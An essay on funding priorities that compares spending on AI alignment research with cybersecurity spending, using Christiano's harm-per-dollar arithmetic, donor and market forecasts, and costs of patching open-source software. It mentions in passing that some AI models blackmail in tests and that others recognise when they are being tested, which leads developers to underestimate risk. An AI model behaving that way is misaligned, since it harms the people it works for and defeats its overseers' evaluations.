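The research firm Gartner forecasts that organisations will spend $247.5 billion on security products and services in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* (2026). About half of that would go to software, 38 percent to services such as consulting and monitoring, and the rest to network security. Gartner (2025) put the 2025 total at $213 billion.

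IDC, a rival firm, forecasts a higher total of $308 billion, including $150 billion from American buyers (Perini and Soltysik, 2026, *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026*). Banking, central government, capital markets, telecommunications and healthcare account for more than a third of the total. Both firms count what organisations buy, so their figures presumably exclude the salaries of a bank's own security staff and the time that Microsoft's engineers spend on patches.

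AI's new hacking abilities have barely affected these totals so far. In September 2025, *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) put Gartner's figure for 2026 at $244 billion. A year later, after models had learned to break into whole simulated networks, the forecast was only 1.4 percent higher.

Spending on alignment research is harder to estimate, because AI companies do a lot of the research themselves and there is no reliable public figure for what they spend. Donors are more open about their spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 donors, whose donations total about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because a few of the donors give to one another. They also include policy work and training courses, and the OpenAI Foundation's share includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.

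More than half of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. According to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

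Money for alignment research in the narrow sense is much scarcer. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up in July 2025, has £27 million in total and has announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. Even so, the field is much larger than it was in 2017, when all AI safety work cost about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

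### Christiano's arithmetic

When Barak said in 2022 that he found prevention more attractive than alignment, Christiano replied that cybersecurity received 100 to 1,000 times as much money as alignment research, though he expected alignment failures to harm society about ten times as much as cybersecurity failures. If he was right, an extra dollar should probably go to alignment research.

The calculation divides the harm at stake in each field, H, by the yearly spending on it, S. With the subscript a for alignment and c for cybersecurity, alignment's advantage per dollar is

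(Hₐ/H꜀) × (S꜀/Sₐ).

If alignment failures do 10 times as much harm as cybersecurity failures, and cybersecurity gets 100 to 1,000 times as much spending, then alignment has 1,000 to 10,000 times as much at stake per dollar. Christiano thought other reasonable estimates of the harm ratio would be within one or two orders of magnitude of his estimate of 10. If the ratio were two orders of magnitude lower, cybersecurity failures would do 10 times as much harm as alignment failures, but alignment would still have 10 to 100 times as much at stake per dollar.

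The figures for 2025 and 2026 give a smaller advantage. The last row adds an invented $2 billion for AI companies' alignment work.

| Spending figures | Cybersecurity's budget relative to alignment's | Advantage if alignment failures cost 10 times as much | Advantage if they cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022, low | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Christiano, 2022, high | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
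| Gartner and donors, 2025 | 376 | 3,760 | 38 |
| Gartner and donors, 2026 | 134 | 1,340 | 13 |
| IDC and donors, 2026 | 166 | 1,660 | 17 |
| Gartner, donors and AI companies, 2026 | 64 | 640 | 6 |

Alignment's advantage shrank by almost two thirds in one year, because donations to alignment research more than tripled while security spending rose by a sixth. Even with a harm ratio of one tenth, the assumption least favourable to alignment, the advantage would not disappear soon. Donors would have to give about $25 billion a year before the two fields had equal stakes per dollar.

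### What the arithmetic assumes

A funder needs to know how much harm the next dollar would remove, but dividing the harm from a problem (H) by the spending on it (S) gives an average. The two are proportional if every doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. The share solved then grows as k ln S, where k measures how tractable the problem is, and the next dollar removes kH/S of harm. Christiano's comparison leaves out k, which amounts to assuming that k is the same in both fields.

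Doubling the donors' budget for AI safety would cost $1.85 billion, and doubling the world's security budget would cost $247.5 billion. To cancel a 1,340-fold advantage for alignment research, doubling the security budget would have to solve 1,340 times as large a share of the security problem as doubling the safety budget would solve of the alignment problem. Only someone who thinks alignment research has almost no chance of success could believe that. To cancel a 13-fold advantage, the share would have to be 13 times as large, which is quite possible if methods that work on today's models fail on a superintelligence.

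The harms also overlap, since a misaligned AI may do some of its damage by hacking. Suppose alignment failures would cause 100 units of harm and ordinary cybersecurity failures 10, but a fifth of the alignment harm depends on insecure computers. Perfect security would then prevent 30 units instead of 10, and the ratio of harm prevented by solving alignment to harm prevented by perfect security would fall from 10 to about 3. This correction is well within Christiano's margin of error.

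A more serious problem is that organisations spend most of the $247.5 billion on protecting themselves. When a bank buys better monitoring, a nearby hospital is no safer. The total does not show whether anybody is paying to repair the free image library that both of them use. Shared defences might therefore be badly underfunded, even if security as a whole has far too much money to be a good cause.

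### The cost of repairing shared software

The cost of fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software is extremely uncertain. One rough estimate, posted on an online forum, has a median of about $1.9 billion and a 90 percent interval from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean is around $140 billion because a few very expensive possibilities raise it. The author built the estimate with an AI model's help and suspects it is too low because it leaves out the costs of setting up the project, paying human reviewers and testing the fixes. It also leaves out flaws that appear only when different programs interact.

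The median cost is less than three days of the world's security spending but slightly more than AI safety donors expect to give in all of 2026. If the possible costs follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the interval fairly well, there is about a one in eight chance that $100 million would cover the whole job.

Project Glasswing's counts of software flaws provide a check on the forum estimate. In November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. At $152 each, the average cost of a task in DARPA's competition, AI systems could draft patches for all of them for about $680,000. If each patch also took $5,000 worth of a maintainer's time, an invented figure, clearing the backlog would cost around $23 million. At the same prices, patching all the real flaws among the 37,966 candidates would cost about $184 million, assuming that 94 percent are real. That is a tenth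 of the forum estimate's median, but it covers only a little over 1,000 projects and excludes the cost of installing the patches.

These numbers suggest that an extra $100 million could make a visible difference to shared software, but would add only 0.04 percent to total security spending. The forum post's author found that "who pays" was the most urgent gap in plans to have AI repair the world's software, and remarked that Google had attracted attention by giving $600,000 for open-source testing. A European programme spent roughly €340 million on open-source software between 2018 and 2025, or about €42 million a year.

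Money can't fix every flaw this way. Some, such as Spectre and Meltdown, are in the design of the processor itself. Software patches can work around these, but they often slow the computer, and in the worst cases the owner has to replace the chip.

### The same arithmetic with smaller fields

Suppose the world spends $500 million a year on shared defences, and that these could remove a fifth of the harm from cybersecurity failures. Both numbers are invented. If alignment failures would do ten times as much harm as cybersecurity failures, they would do 50 times as much harm as shared defences could prevent. Shared defences get about 0.27 times as much money as the AI safety donors give, so an extra dollar would do 50 × 0.27, or about 13, times as much good in alignment as in shared defences. If alignment failures would instead do a tenth as much harm as cybersecurity failures, the figure is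 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.14, so the dollar would do about seven times as much good in shared defences.

Christiano's conclusion holds across the full range of harm ratios he allowed when the comparison is with all security spending, but not when it is with shared defences.

But supporters of alignment research can narrow their field too. Suppose a neglected part of it receives $100 million a year and could prevent a fifth of the harm from misalignment. Alignment research is then 50 times as good as security under the harm ratio that favours alignment, and half as good under the ratio that favours security. Anyone can make a cause look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. The arithmetic gives a good reason to prefer alignment research to the average purchase of security software, but it cannot rank a grant for maintaining image libraries against a grant for making tests more realistic.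 To compare those grants, a funder would need to know what each project would do and whether it could use the money.

### How fast each field can use more money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found that the number of people working at technical AI safety organisations had grown by about 21 percent a year, and the number of organisations by 24 percent. Donations more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. If the workforce kept growing at its usual rate, donations per worker in 2026 were about 2.7 times those in 2025.

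A common estimate in the early 2020s was that about 300 people did technical alignment research full time. Even if there are now 1,200, the donors' $1.85 billion would come to more than $1.5 million for each, including the many who work for AI companies and need no donations. Much of the money goes elsewhere, such as to policy work and the computing power that experiments need, but experienced researchers now seem scarcer than money.

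Small projects are an exception. According to the bulletin, a funding round by grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding all 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. The Alignment Project typically gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Even if every grant were the largest size, a funder with $100 million would need to find about 75 projects, more than the Alignment Project funded in its first round.

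Large donors have responded by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, and is inviting people to found new ones with budgets that could eventually exceed $200 million. This is a sensible way to spend a lot of money, but a new organisation takes time to hire people, and nobody knows beforehand whether its work will match that of established ones. Returns diminish here because donors who know the field have already funded the projects they liked best.

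AI agents that do research may loosen this limit, because a funder can buy computing power much faster than it can train people. Agents have beaten experienced researchers at correcting ten known alignment failures, which is encouraging, though those failures were already easy to measure. An extra dollar spent on automated research may therefore do a lot to reduce blackmail rates but very little to establish whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

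The commercial cybersecurity market could absorb an extra $100 million in a few hours with no noticeable effect, while the shared projects with the best records are small. Let's Encrypt's budget in 2020 was about $3.35 million, so $100 million would have run it for about 30 years, but spending it all at once would not have encrypted 30 times as much of the web. Open-source maintenance has room to grow, but most people who understand a given library already maintain it, and some of them have asked for fewer bug reports.

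Paying directly for protection is the least effective way for an outside funder to improve security at AI companies. If Ladish was right that the highest level of security would take about a third of a company's budget, $100 million from a donor would make little difference. The same money could make a large difference to research on how to reach that level, which perhaps 120 people have worked on seriously.

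### Whether the work finishes in time

A project can only prevent a disaster if it finishes before the disaster happens. If dangerous AI systems have a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, a project that takes one year has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and one that takes five years has a 33 percent chance. To be worth the same money, the slower project has to do almost two and a half times as much good if it finishes in time. This counts against the highest level of security at AI companies, which Ladish expected to need five years of research, and against the more theoretical kinds of alignment research.

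Defenders have even less time to repair shared software if open-weight models acquire the leading models' hacking abilities within four to seven months. Waiting would make the repairs cheaper as AI prices fall, but attackers would also benefit from the lower prices.

Alignment research has the advantage that its results are easier to distribute than security fixes. A new training method reaches everyone who uses a company's model as soon as the company releases the next version, whereas each hospital has to install the fix for an image library separately. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a good method can have a large effect with few adopters. They have to be the right companies, though, and a single developer that refuses to use the method can undo some of the benefit.

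Short deadlines also favour security because a patched server is useful immediately, even if dangerous AI takes 20 years to arrive. Some alignment research is immediately useful too, since customers do not want an assistant that lies to them, but companies are willing to pay for that research.

### Side effects

Donors who fund alignment research may pay for work that developers would have funded themselves. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that alignment work often makes AI systems more useful as well as safer, so developers already have a strong reason to do it. If a company would have covered 80 percent of a $10 million project, a donor who pays for all of it adds only $2 million of research. Guest and colleagues recommend that public funders choose work that greatly reduces large risks but does little to make AI systems more useful.

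Alignment research may speed up AI development. A model that follows instructions better earns more money for its developer and is more useful for building the next one. If dangerous systems arrive a year earlier as a result, everyone else working on safety has a year less to do it. Patching a hospital's scanner doesn't speed up AI development, but using AI to repair software does somewhat, because it brings AI companies revenue and gives them a reason to make their models better at finding flaws.

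Guest and colleagues describe a further danger, that research can make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a system would earn $10 million, and a failure would cost the developer $100 million but society $1 billion. With a 15 percent chance of failure, the developer expects to lose $15 million and keeps the system off the market. Alignment researchers then reduce the chance to 5 percent. The developer's expected loss falls to $5 million, so it releases the system. Society gains $10 million but has an expected loss of $50 million, a net expected loss of $40 million. The research would have benefited society if it had brought the chance of failure below 1 percent. Making the developer liable for the full $1 billion would also have prevented the loss, because the developer would then have kept the system off the market even at 5 percent.

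A test that models have learned to recognise makes this more likely, because the developer may believe the chance of failure is 1 percent when it is 5 percent. Security can have the same effect, since a company that feels well protected may put a risky agent in charge of more of its network.

Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that funders can control these problems. Some of the remedies they propose are security measures. Protecting model weights would stop reckless groups from stealing and releasing an unsafe system, and patching vulnerabilities would limit the damage when someone misuses a well-aligned model.
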